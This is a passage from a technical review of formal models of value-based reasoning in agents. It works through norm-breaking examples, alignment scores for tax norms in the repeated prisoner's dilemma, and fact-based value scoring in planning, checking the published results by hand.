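This is a common scale for all values, but the agent doesn't add the amounts. The formula is equivalent to multiplying together how far each value falls short of 1, then subtracting the product from 1. At the party, fun falls short by 0.4 and contact with friends by 0.6, so the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. A very high level for a single value can therefore beat good levels for several. An option that reaches 0.95 for one value and 0 for all others scores 0.95, whereas an option that reaches 0.6 for three values scores only 0.936. The minimums partly protect against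 such lopsided choices, because arguments based on them take priority over arguments based on the combined score alone. The score then decides between options that meet the minimums.

The lowest possible score is 0, even for an action that harms a value. Going to a party that damages a friendship would get the same score for friendship as staying at home. However, the adjustment for importance can depend on the current level, as with the charge of a phone battery. In the function printed in the 2021 paper, raising the charge from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the adjusted level from 0.02 to 0.34, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the adjusted level only from 0.51 to 0.53. So this model, too, can make the same gain count for more when an agent has little.

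### Breaking a norm for the sake of a value

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, distinguish values for which more is always better from values for which a certain amount is enough. In their example, people at a feast eventually have enough food, and more may harm them. They compare this distinction with Zurek's two kinds of abstract goal. But they leave degrees of promotion to future work and keep the plus, minus and equals labels on transitions, because their main question is when an agent should break a norm.

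Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that nobody who writes a norm can foresee every situation. A town might put bollards at the entrance to a park to keep vehicles out and protect the people inside. If somebody in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, and the norm endangers the people it was meant to protect. With a fine instead of bollards, the ambulance driver could enter but would still be discouraged from doing so. Bench-Capon and Modgil want the agent to know which values a norm serves, so that it can recognise when obeying the norm would defeat those values.

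Their detailed example is the British rule that drivers must keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. A stationary obstacle blocks the driver's lane, a car is approaching in the other lane, and both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions. The table lists some of them.

| Driver | Oncoming driver | Values demoted |
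|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Continues | Driver's progress and safety |
| Stops | Continues | Driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | Both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | Oncoming driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | Oncoming driver's progress and safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Continues | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

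Driving on in the left lane obeys the norm but ends in a collision with the obstacle. Stopping also obeys it, and the driver loses only progress. Changing lane breaks the norm and turns out well for the driver if the other car stops, but causes a head-on collision if it doesn't. Drivers who care more about safety than progress will therefore stop. A sufficiently reckless driver will change lane and rely on the other driver to be more careful.

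If no car is approaching, changing lane demotes none of the agent's values. It is better than stopping, which demotes progress, and better than mounting the pavement, which might injure a pedestrian, however unlikely that is. The agent's values thus determine both that it should break the norm and how. The agent needs no figures for this, unlike Shams and colleagues' agent, which decides whether a violation is worthwhile by subtracting a penalty from the worth of a goal.

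The clear road is an easy case, because one action is at least as good as the others for every value. The park is also easy, because letting the ambulance in serves the same safety that the norm protects. Otherwise the agent has to compare different values. Bench-Capon and Modgil do this by ranking the values and using only the highest-ranked value that each transition affects, so the agent never compares amounts. This makes risk hard to deal with. An agent that ranks safety first and treats any chance of a collision as a demotion of safety might wait behind a parked car for as long as there is any traffic. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention calculating expected values as an alternative for uncertain outcomes, but that would require numbers for how bad a collision and a delay are, which the labels don't include.

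Two agents with different rankings can also disagree about whether a violation is justified. In another of Bench-Capon and Modgil's examples, based on Aesop's fable, an ant promises to pay a grasshopper in food for singing all summer. The harvest then fails, and the ant has no food to spare. It pays and starves if it ranks justice above its own life, and breaks the agreement if it ranks its life higher. Bench-Capon and Modgil think either choice can be justified, and quote Thomas Aquinas's view that taking another person's property in urgent need is not really theft.

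Bench-Capon and Modgil don't accept every ranking, though. Refusing to pay the grasshopper after a good harvest would be wrong, even if the ant had a ranking that supported it. An agent that may break norms therefore needs a ranking that its society finds acceptable. They suggest deriving one from court decisions, which often show what value the judge put first, and from fables and parables, which were written to recommend particular priorities. These sources may allow several rankings, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think some diversity among agents could be welcome.

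## Norms scored by the change of state they bring, 2019 to 2023

Bench-Capon and Modgil's agent decides whether to break an existing norm. The people who write norms must first choose which one to adopt. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to calculate how well each candidate norm serves a value, first presented at a workshop in 2019. The method scores every change of state that can happen under a norm and averages the scores. Serramia and colleagues, who score actions directly, single out this proposal because it defines its scores formally, unlike most work that uses such scores.

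### Preferences between states

For each agent $\alpha$ and value $v$, Sierra and colleagues define a function over pairs of states:

$$\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s, s') \in [-1, 1]$$

The number is positive if the agent prefers $s'$ to $s$ with respect to the value, negative if it prefers $s$, and zero if it likes them equally. If an action leads from $s$ to $s'$, the number is the action's impact on the value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's labels also depend on a pair of states, and van der Weide and colleagues had already defined a value as an ordering of states, but neither included an amount.

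The amount has to come from properties that matter to the value. For equality between men and women, Sierra and colleagues mention equal salaries and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. They write $\Phi_v$ for the relevant properties and require that

$$\mathrm{Prf}_{v}(s, s') = f\big(P(s \models \Phi_v),\ P(s' \models \Phi_v)\big)$$

Here $P(s \models \Phi_v)$ is the probability that state $s$ satisfies the properties. Sierra and colleagues equate this probability with the degree to which $s$ satisfies them, but the two can differ. If women earn 95% of what men earn, the state is close to equal pay, but the probability that pay is equal is zero. Sierra and colleagues leave both $f$ and $P$ to future work, so a designer has to write a separate formula for each value.

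### Several values and several people

In a footnote, Sierra and colleagues accept that judging values by outcomes eventually commits them to commensurable values, though not to any particular way of combining them. The method they give as an example is the average:

$$\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{V}(s,s') = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s')$$

The average is a weighted sum in which every value has the same weight. Sierra and colleagues assume that people and societies order their values by importance, but the average doesn't use that order.

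A group can average its members' preferences in the same way. The result is then the same whether it combines values or people first, but with other methods the order can matter. Suppose two tenants, Maria and Tom, are considering a camera in their shared hallway. Maria scores the change at +0.8 for security and −0.6 for privacy, while Tom scores it at +0.2 and 0. They average across values but take the lower score across people, to protect whoever is worse off. If they combine values first, each tenant has an average of +0.1, so the group's score is +0.1 and they would install the camera. If they combine people first, the lower scores are +0.2 for security and −0.6 for privacy, so the group's score is −0.2 and they would not install it.

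### How a norm gets its score

In this model, a norm changes the state that an action leads to. Without taxes, receiving a salary increases a worker's money by the full amount, but under a 20% income tax it adds only 80% of the salary. Agents can't evade the tax, because the model allows only actions that comply with the rules. The norm therefore works like the bollards at the entrance to Bench-Capon and Modgil's park, rather than like a fine that a driver can choose to risk.

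A path is a sequence of transitions in which each one starts where the previous one ended. Sierra and colleagues define the alignment of norm $n$ with value $v$ as the average preference per transition:

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|} \mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{\sum_{p} |p|}$$

The variable $p$ runs over all the paths possible under the norm, and $|p|$ is the number of transitions in a path. The states before and after the $d$-th transition are $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$. The norm is aligned with the value if the result is positive and misaligned if it is negative. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues take a random sample of paths of equal length. They compare two norms by subtracting one alignment from the other.

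### Two players and three taxes

Sierra and colleagues try this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Three norms apply different taxes to the gains. The incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The fixed tax takes a third of every gain. Neither tax returns the money to the players. The table gives the gains of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after tax.

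| Choices | No tax | Incremental tax | Fixed tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| $\alpha$ cooperates, $\beta$ defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| $\alpha$ defects, $\beta$ cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

A state consists of the players' accumulated gains, $x$ for $\alpha$ and $y$ for $\beta$. Sierra and colleagues give four formulas for how $\alpha$ might understand equality. The next table lists each formula by name, with its results for two untaxed rounds. Each player starts both rounds with 12 units. In one round $\alpha$ gains 9 and $\beta$ gains nothing, and in the other $\beta$ gains 9 and $\alpha$ gains nothing.

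| Reading | Formula | $\alpha$ gains 9 | $\beta$ gains 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | $\frac{\lvert x-y\rvert}{\max(x,y)} - \frac{\lvert x'-y'\rvert}{\max(x',y')}$ | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Equality with own gain | $\left(1-\frac{\lvert y'-x'\rvert}{\max(x',y')}\right)\cdot\frac{x'-x}{\max(x',x)}$ | +0.24 | 0 |
| Relative gain | $\frac{x'-x}{2\max(x',x)} - \frac{y'-y}{2\max(y',y)}$ | +0.21 | −0.21 |
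| Own gain | $\frac{x'-x}{\max(x',x)}$ | +0.43 | 0 |

Own gain suits a player who doesn't care about equality. Sierra and colleagues describe relative gain as preferring a higher personal gain only if equality is not lower. But the formula gives +0.21 when $\alpha$ pulls ahead of a player who had the same amount, so it rewards what the description rules out. Equality with own gain also gives a positive score in that round. Accumulated gains never fall in this game, so neither this formula nor own gain can be negative, and no tax could count as misaligned under them.

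For each reading, Sierra and colleagues sample 20,000 games of ten rounds, in which each player either always makes the same choice or chooses at random. They publish only the resulting rankings of the taxes. "Incremental" in the table means that the incremental tax ranks first and the other two tie.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Equality alone | Equality with own gain | Relative gain | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
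| Cooperates | Random | Incremental | Tie | Tie | No tax, then fixed, then incremental |
| Defects | Random | Incremental | Tie | Tie | Unclear in print |
| Random | Cooperates | Incremental | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Random | Defects | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental | Fixed last, others tie |
| Random | Random | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Sierra and colleagues conclude that a strong supporter of equality should favour the incremental tax. Moderate supporters favour it only when $\beta$ always defects and therefore earns more than they do.

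### Checking the rankings by hand

The tie between the fixed tax and no tax under equality alone has a simple explanation. The fixed tax multiplies every gain by 2/3. If both players start with nothing, it also multiplies their accumulated gains by 2/3, and this factor cancels:

$$\frac{\left|\tfrac{2}{3}x-\tfrac{2}{3}y\right|}{\max\left(\tfrac{2}{3}x,\tfrac{2}{3}y\right)} = \frac{|x-y|}{\max(x,y)}$$

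The two must therefore tie in every possible game, so no sampling is needed to compare them. The incremental tax differs because it takes a larger share of the largest gains. Suppose $\alpha$ always cooperates, while $\beta$ cooperates in five rounds and defects in five. Without tax they finish with 30 and 75, so the gap is 60% of the larger amount. With the fixed tax they finish with 20 and 50, and the gap is still 60%. With the incremental tax they finish with 15 and 35, and the gap falls to 57%.

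The tie depends on measuring the gap as a proportion. In money, the fixed tax reduces the gap from 45 to 30, so someone who cares about absolute differences would prefer it to no tax.

Dividing by the ten rounds gives alignments of −0.060 for no tax and for the fixed tax, and −0.057 for the incremental tax. All three are misaligned with equality. The players start out perfectly equal, so a positive score is impossible under any tax. A norm's alignment compares later states with earlier ones, not with what would have happened without the norm. Finding out whether a tax helps therefore requires subtracting the alignment for no tax, which gives the incremental tax an advantage of only 0.003.

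Some of the published rankings don't follow from the formulas. Sierra and colleagues explain the tie for two random players by saying that random play leads to an egalitarian society. Random play does equalize the players' average gains over many games, but the formula measures the inequality in each game before averaging. Suppose that in ten rounds $\alpha$ alone defects four times, $\beta$ alone defects twice, both cooperate twice and both defect twice. The gap between their total gains is 33% of the larger total without tax and 29% with the incremental tax. The incremental tax reduces this percentage in every game that ends unequally, provided both players gained the same amount in at least one round, so it should rank first under equality alone for random players too.

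The rankings for own gain raise a similar problem. If both players start with nothing, the factor of 2/3 cancels in all four formulas, so having no tax should never rank above the fixed tax. A starting sum would explain why it sometimes does, because a gain of 6 is then a larger proportional increase than a gain of 4. But a starting sum would also break the tie between them when equality is the only value. If each player began with 10 and $\beta$ then defected against a cooperating $\alpha$, the gap between the players would be 47% of the larger amount without tax and 38% with the fixed tax. No equal starting sum produces both the own-gain rankings and the equality tie exactly.

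### When only the endpoints matter

Under equality alone, the preference is a difference between the scores of two single states. If $g(s)$ is the score of a state, then

$$\mathrm{Prf}(s,s') = g(s') - g(s)$$

For equality alone, $g(s)$ is $-|x-y|/\max(x,y)$. The scores of the intermediate states cancel when one adds the preferences along a path from $s_0$ to $s_l$:

$$[g(s_1)-g(s_0)] + [g(s_2)-g(s_1)] + \dots + [g(s_l)-g(s_{l-1})] = g(s_l) - g(s_0)$$

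The total depends only on where the path starts and ends. The converse also holds if every state is reachable from one reference state. Suppose all paths between the same two states have the same total, and let $g(s)$ be the total from the reference state to $s$. Extending a path that ends at $s$ with a step to $s'$ adds $\mathrm{Prf}(s,s')$ to the total, which must then equal $g(s')$, so $\mathrm{Prf}(s,s') = g(s') - g(s)$.

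Equality alone therefore can't distinguish a steadily equal path from one with large swings. If $\alpha$ exploits $\beta$ for five rounds and $\beta$ then exploits $\alpha$ for five, both finish with 45 and the path scores 0, the same as ten rounds of cooperation. To account for what happens along the way, a designer would have to include it in the state, for example by recording how many rounds ended unequally.

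The score also shrinks as the path gets longer. If $\alpha$ always defects and $\beta$ always cooperates, $\beta$ never earns anything. The first round scores −1, and every later round scores 0 because inequality is already at its maximum. The average is −0.1 after ten rounds and −0.01 after a hundred, although inequality is the same in both cases. Alignments from paths of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even though all lie between −1 and 1.

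Own gain is not a difference between state scores. An increase from 0 to 12 scores 1 in a single step, but 1 + 0.5 if the player first reaches 6. The order of the gains also affects the score. Suppose $\alpha$ defects twice, while $\beta$ defects once and cooperates once. They finish with 12 and 3 either way. If $\beta$ defects first, $\alpha$ gains 3 and then 9, which scores 1 + 0.75. If $\beta$ cooperates first, $\alpha$ gains 9 and then 3, which scores 1 + 0.25. Delaying the large gains could therefore improve a norm's alignment.

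If an agent's money can fall as well as rise, own gain could give a positive score to a path that ends where it began. Going from 10 to 15, then to 20 and back to 10 scores 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/2, or about +0.08. A norm that kept the agent repeating this loop would count as aligned, even though the agent gains nothing. Sierra and colleagues' general definition allows such formulas. Scoring each change as the difference between state scores would prevent the problem, because any path that returns to its starting point would then total zero.

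### Scoring states instead of changes

Later work from the same institute moved away from scoring changes. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, use the same game and still average over transitions, but their equality score depends only on the state after each round:

$$1 - 2\cdot\frac{|x'-y'|}{x'+y'}$$

They consider this more helpful because the players start from perfect equality. It also makes time spent in inequality count toward the score. Ten rounds of cooperation now score 1, while five rounds of exploitation in each direction score about −0.29.

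Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, score only the final state. They simulate 200 agents with random initial wealth between 0 and 100, ten of whom try to evade taxes. They search for the tax rates, redistribution shares, detection rate and fine that give the best average score over 500 paths of ten steps. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. Fairness is highest when all the evaders end up in the poorest fifth of the population.

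The best rules for equality score 0.95 on equality but −0.28 on fairness. The best rules for fairness score 0.93 on fairness and 0.60 on equality. Montes and Sierra conclude that the two values are very incompatible under the equality rules but somewhat compatible under the fairness rules.

Scoring the change would have led to a different conclusion. Wealth distributed uniformly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 1/3, so equality starts at about +0.33. About a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest fifth, so fairness starts at about −0.6. The equality rules therefore raise fairness from −0.6 to −0.28, and the fairness rules raise equality from 0.33 to 0.60. Both sets of rules promote both values, although fairness is still negative under the equality rules. The change is the right measure for judging whether a policy helps, but judging whether the resulting society is acceptable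 requires the final score.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, give the final-state measure in general form and combine equality and fairness by multiplying their scores. They multiply so that the combined score is high only when a society promotes both values. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give only 0.09. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative too. But when only one score is negative, raising the other lowers the combined score. With fairness at −0.28, raising equality from 0.1 to 0.95 lowers the combined score from −0.03 to −0.27. A program that maximised this score would therefore avoid greater equality until it had brought fairness above zero.

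### Which transitions actually happen

Sierra and colleagues give all transitions the same weight and acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because norms make some states more likely than others and agents don't choose at random. This assumption strongly affects the scores in their game. A player who considers only the current round defects under all three taxes, because defecting always earns more. Two such players earn the same amount in every round, so all three taxes score 0 under equality alone. The incremental tax has an advantage only because equal weighting counts rounds that these players would never play.

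Sierra and colleagues assume that norms influence behaviour through incentives, but their experiment leaves this influence out. The incremental tax reduces the reward for mutual cooperation from 6 to 3, which is also what each player gets if both defect. Players might well stop trying to cooperate under such a tax, but the simulated players choose the same way under every tax.

Montes and Sierra use strategies instead of assuming equal likelihood, but they leave out taxes. In one version, each player cooperates with a fixed probability, and they look for pairs of probabilities at which neither player could improve its own alignment by changing alone. If both players pursue equality, any pair of equal probabilities qualifies. If one or both pursue personal gain, both always defect. When only one pursues gain, this happens because the player who wants equality does best by copying the other.

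Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate Sierra and colleagues' model as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. They keep the preference function and the idea that norms alter transitions, but they change the average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{|p|}$$

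Here $N$ is the number of paths possible under the norm. The formula averages the preferences within each path and then averages the results across paths, so a short path counts as much as a long one. Suppose one path has a single transition that scores −1 and the only other path has nine transitions that all score 0. Sierra and colleagues' formula gives −0.1, while Barez and Torr's gives −0.5. The two formulas agree when all paths have the same length, as in Sierra and colleagues' samples.

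Markov decision processes usually include the probability of each transition, but Barez and Torr also treat all paths as equally likely. Their example is a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Driving fast turns a safe state into an unsafe one with probability 0.8, and an unsafe state into an accident with probability 0.6. On the value of safety, the first change scores −0.2 and the second scores −0.4. Barez and Torr report an alignment of 0 for the norm "always drive slow" and about −0.22 for "drive fast when safe".

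They say that four paths are possible under the fast norm but describe only the one that leads from safe to unsafe to accident, which averages −0.3. If the car keeps driving fast and otherwise stays in the same state, there are exactly four paths of two steps:

| Path | Average preference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, unsafe, accident | −0.3 | 0.48 |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe | −0.1 | 0.32 |
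| Safe, safe, unsafe | −0.1 | 0.16 |
| Safe, safe, safe | 0 | 0.04 |

Equal weights give an alignment of −0.125, and the stated probabilities give −0.192. Neither matches the reported −0.22, so Barez and Torr may have considered other paths. In this reconstruction, equal weights make the norm look considerably safer than it is, because the most likely path is the one that ends in an accident.

The score of 0 for driving slowly also depends on leaving out the probabilities. Barez and Torr state that a slow car in a safe state stays safe with probability 0.9, so one time in ten it moves to one of the other two states. If that is the unsafe state, the first step has an expected score of −0.02, and the slow norm is no longer neutral, though it is still better for safety. Barez and Torr mention path probabilities as a possible extension and acknowledge that nobody has tested their method empirically.

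## Values attached to the results of actions, 2020 to 2024

Sierra and colleagues' preference function requires a formula for each value that can compare any two states. A designer can simplify this by scoring single facts instead. If the fact "the rubbish is in the bin" promotes civility, so does every action that puts the rubbish in the bin, whether the agent carries it or sweeps it in. This is a postcondition formalisation, because the score is attached to a fact that holds after the action.

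### A number for each value and fact

Jazon Szabo, Jose Such and Natalia Criado presented a model of this kind in "Understanding the role of values and norms in practical reasoning" in September 2020. They added an explicit representation of values, using some of Schwartz's ten, to a belief-desire-intention agent that already reasoned about norms. Societies often protect their values through norms. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms* (2020) describes the aim as agents that reason about those norms in a value-aligned way. Szabo, Such and Criado also wanted the agent's actions to fit its user's values.

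The agent's knowledge about values consists of statements in two forms:

$$promote(v, \gamma, n) \qquad demote(v, \gamma, n)$$

Here $v$ is a value, $\gamma$ is a fact that an action can bring about, and $n$ is the extent to which that fact promotes or demotes the value, with 0 for no effect. Having two forms allows the same fact to both promote and demote a value. For example, a camera in a hallway might promote security by 0.6 because it deters burglars, and demote it by 0.2 because a burglar could hack it to find out when the tenants are away. A single signed number would record only the difference, +0.4, which is the same score as a camera that promotes security by 0.4 and has no drawback. Szabo, Such and Criado note that in domains where such double effects make no sense, the designer could require one of the two numbers to be 0.

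Statements of this form don't determine how an agent should combine effects on different values. If the camera also demotes privacy by 0.3, the agent needs a further rule to decide whether to install it. Some of the same authors later proposed such a rule, which uses hyperreal numbers, a number system that includes infinitely large quantities.

### A minimum score for each value

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, also score facts but never combine the scores. Their model extends Zurek's idea of a minimum level for each value. In one example, that idea led John to drink exactly one lager.

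Each agent has a value profile, which gives every value a number for its importance. A second function gives every fact a number for each value. Wyner and colleagues call both numbers weights. They use the number in the profile as a minimum, so an agent sets a higher standard for a value it considers important, and they don't multiply anything by either number. In their example, somebody who cares little about the taste of coffee drinks both good and bad coffee, while somebody who cares a lot rejects the bad coffee.

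If $m(v)$ is the agent's minimum for value $v$ and $s(v,p)$ is the score of fact $p$ on that value, the set of acceptable facts is:

$$\{\,p : \text{there is no value } v \text{ with } s(v,p) < m(v)\,\}$$

The table shows their worked example, with four facts and two values, Q and P, which could be privacy and law enforcement.

| Fact | Score on Q (minimum 1) | Score on P (minimum 2) | Acceptable |
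|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 2 | 1 | No |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| $p_4$ | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Wyner and colleagues describe this agent as having high requirements for Q and lower ones for P, but their numbers and definition imply the opposite. One fact, $p_1$, fails because it scores 1 on P. It would still fail with a score of 100 on Q, which would give it by far the highest total.

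The agent compares a fact's score on a value only with the agent's minimum for that value. A designer could therefore replace the scores 1, 2 and 3 on P with 10, 20 and 500, change the minimum from 2 to 20, and get the same acceptable facts. The model needs only an ordinal scale for each value and no way to convert scores between values.

A fact can also have a question mark instead of a number, which means that the value isn't relevant to it. Such a fact always passes for that value, because no comparison with a question mark is true. A score of 0 can stand for irrelevance in a weighted sum, where it has no effect, but here it is compared with the minimum. If the minimum for privacy is 1 and the designer gives "the rubbish is in the bin" a 0 for privacy, the agent isn't allowed to put rubbish in the bin.

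### From acceptable facts to permitted actions

Wyner and colleagues use STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, to turn acceptable facts into a restriction on behaviour. STRIPS describes an action by four sets of facts: those that must be true beforehand, those that must be false beforehand, those the action makes true and those it makes false. All other facts stay the same. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

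Wyner and colleagues add the condition that the facts an action makes true and the facts in the agent's goal must all be acceptable to the agent. The facts that must hold before the action need not be acceptable, so an agent may act in a bad situation and may leave it as bad as it was.

Their example of planning uses the same four facts, of which only $p_1$ is unacceptable. They leave the facts abstract, but one could imagine a care robot for which $p_1$ means that its camera is recording in the bedroom, $p_2$ that it is in the bedroom, $p_3$ that it has found the patient's medicine and $p_4$ that the patient has the medicine. At the start, the camera is recording and the robot is in the bedroom. The goal is $p_4$. There are four actions:

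- O1 requires $p_1$ and $p_2$, makes $p_3$ true and makes $p_1$ false. The robot finds the medicine and switches the camera off.
- O2 requires $p_2$ and makes $p_3$ true. The robot finds the medicine and leaves the camera alone.
- O3 requires $p_3$ and makes $p_4$ true. The robot hands over the medicine.
- O3′ requires $p_3$ and makes both $p_4$ and $p_1$ true. The robot hands over the medicine and sets the camera recording.

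| Plan | Facts true at the end | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| O1, then O3 | $p_2, p_3, p_4$ | Yes |
| O2, then O3 | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | Yes |
| O1, then O3′ | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | No |
| O2, then O3′ | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | No |

Wyner and colleagues implemented the model in Prolog, and their program finds the two permitted plans. They call the second subideal because the camera is still recording at the end, but leave the choice between permitted plans to future work. They describe the model as a satisficing form of consequentialism, meaning that it judges actions by their consequences, which need only be good enough.

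A small change to the value profile can leave the agent without a plan. If the minimum for Q rises from 1 to 2, $p_4$ becomes unacceptable, so the robot can no longer have the goal of giving the patient the medicine. Morgan and Wyner (2026) discuss a related difficulty in *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*. They use preferences to rank actions with respect to a goal, and say that a moral conflict arises when no single action respects all the agent's values.

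The condition on actions also has a gap, because it covers only the facts an action makes true, not those it makes false. Suppose the designer of Hal and Carla's world includes the fact "Carla is alive". An action that kills Carla makes this fact false and needn't make any unacceptable fact true, so the model permits it. If the designer writes "Carla is dead" as a separate fact, the model forbids the same action. The designer could also protect Carla by including her survival in the goal.

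### Scoring facts once

These models are attractive in practice mainly because the designer scores each fact once and every action inherits the scores. With 20 facts and five values, the designer fills in 100 scores. Scoring actions directly would take 1,000 for an agent with 200 actions. Twenty facts also allow about a million states and a trillion pairs of states, so labelling transitions one by one is infeasible, even if most of them could never happen. To add a new action to a fact-based model, the designer only has to list its effects. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, found that the most common limitation in the 57 articles they reviewed was complexity, including the work of comparing many transitions on many values.

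Wyner and colleagues also argue that scoring facts makes clear what is good or bad about a result. A plus on a transition applies to the change as a whole, so it doesn't show which fact is the reason for it. *States, goals and values* had already partly fixed this by deriving labels from particular goals.

Knowing which fact is responsible helps explain a robot's choices. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, give each fact a single moral score rather than a separate score for each value. When a user asks why a robot chose one plan instead of another, a program generates an alternative plan and explains the ethical differences. In a user study, the explanations helped people understand the principles behind the robot's plans.

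Actions inherit their scores from the facts they bring about, so "the patient has the medicine" promotes health equally whether the robot bought the medicine or stole it. To distinguish the two, the designer has to remember to add a fact such as "the pharmacist has been robbed", as with lies in a system of labelled transitions.

### Facts that were already true

Suppose "the front door is locked" promotes security by 2, and the door is already locked. Whether locking it again promotes security depends on which facts the model counts.

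| Facts that count | Locking the door again | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All facts true afterwards | 2 | 2 |
| All facts the action lists as effects | 2 | 0 |
| Only facts that were false before | 0 | 0 |

The second rule is dangerous if the agent adds up its scores over a plan, because a robot could earn 2 points every time it turned the key. The first rule avoids this by scoring only the final state. The third rule also avoids this, but its score depends on the states before and after the action, so it is really a state-change formalisation.

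The third rule gives no credit for keeping a good fact true. According to Morgan and Wyner's review, Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals, which are goals to keep true what is already true. In STRIPS, facts stay true until an action changes them, so maintenance takes no effort. A fire, however, goes out if nobody tends it. Under the third rule, tending it and letting it go out both score 0, unless the designer also gives a negative score to "the room is cold".

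Krarup and colleagues use the first rule for what they call utilitarianism. They illustrate it with the trolley problem, in which a train is about to kill five people and a conductor can pull a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. "Five will die" scores −5 and its negation +5, while "one will die" scores −1 and its negation +1. The final state is worth −5 + 1 = −4 if the conductor does nothing and 5 − 1 = 4 if the conductor pulls the lever, so utilitarianism requires pulling it.

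They also formalise a do-no-harm principle, which forbids a plan if a bad fact holds at the end and is an effect of some action in the plan. The principle forbids pulling the lever because "one will die" is an effect of that action. It permits refraining because the five were already going to die and their deaths are not an effect of refraining. The two principles give opposite verdicts from the same scores because only do-no-harm ignores bad facts that the agent did not produce.

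But what the do-no-harm principle forbids depends on which effects the designer lists for each action. If the designer listed "five will die" as an effect of refraining, the principle would forbid refraining too, although the outcome would be the same. Likewise, if the care robot finds the medicine without touching the camera, O3 and O3′ lead to the same final state, because the camera is already recording. Wyner and colleagues' model still permits O3 and forbids O3′, because only O3′ has the recording among its listed effects.

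Wyner and colleagues also offer a stricter condition for agents that should improve the situations they act in. An action that requires an unacceptable fact to be true beforehand must make that fact false. O1 satisfies this condition because it switches the camera off. A version of O1 that left the camera on would violate it. O2 also leaves the camera on, but it satisfies the condition because the recording camera isn't among its requirements. A designer who wants the robot to correct every bad situation it meets would have to check the whole state before each action, not only the facts the action mentions.

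### Facts that come in degrees

Facts in these models are either true or false, but many things that affect values come in degrees. For example, an agent can be two minutes late or forty. The number $n$ in $promote(v, \gamma, n)$ doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures how strongly a fact affects a value, and "the agent is late" is the same fact in both.

The usual remedy is to divide the range into several facts. A designer might give −1 for timeliness to "more than 5 minutes late" and −2 to "more than 15 minutes late". Both facts are true of someone who is 20 minutes late, so a model that adds scores gives −3. If the designer meant −2, the first fact must be "between 5 and 15 minutes late". With either wording, arriving 6 minutes late and arriving 14 minutes late get the same score, but arriving 16 minutes late scores 2 points lower with the first wording and 1 point lower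 with the second. Narrower bands reduce these jumps but require more facts, and the designer must specify which band each action leads to.

A model with minimums needs fewer bands. Wyner and colleagues' model only has to class a delay as acceptable or unacceptable for each value, so one boundary per value is enough. However, it ignores differences between delays on the same side of that boundary. The agent is not allowed to cut a delay from 40 minutes to 20 if 20 minutes is still unacceptable, because its action would make an unacceptable fact true.

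Krarup and colleagues' model of the trolley problem uses a single fact for all five people, so a group of six would need a new fact with a new score. If each person had a separate fact, worth −1 if that person will die, the scores would add up to −5 for five deaths and −6 for six.

### Facts that matter only together

An unlocked front door is harmless while somebody is at home, and an empty house is harmless while the door is locked. Together they invite burglars. No sum of scores for single facts can represent this. Let $L$ and $U$ stand for a locked and an unlocked door, and $H$ and $A$ for somebody being at home and everybody being away. If each fact has its own score, the totals for the four situations must satisfy

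$$u(U,A) = u(L,A) + u(U,H) - u(L,H)$$

because each of the four single scores appears equally often on both sides. If the three harmless situations are all worth 0, the dangerous one must be worth 0 as well.

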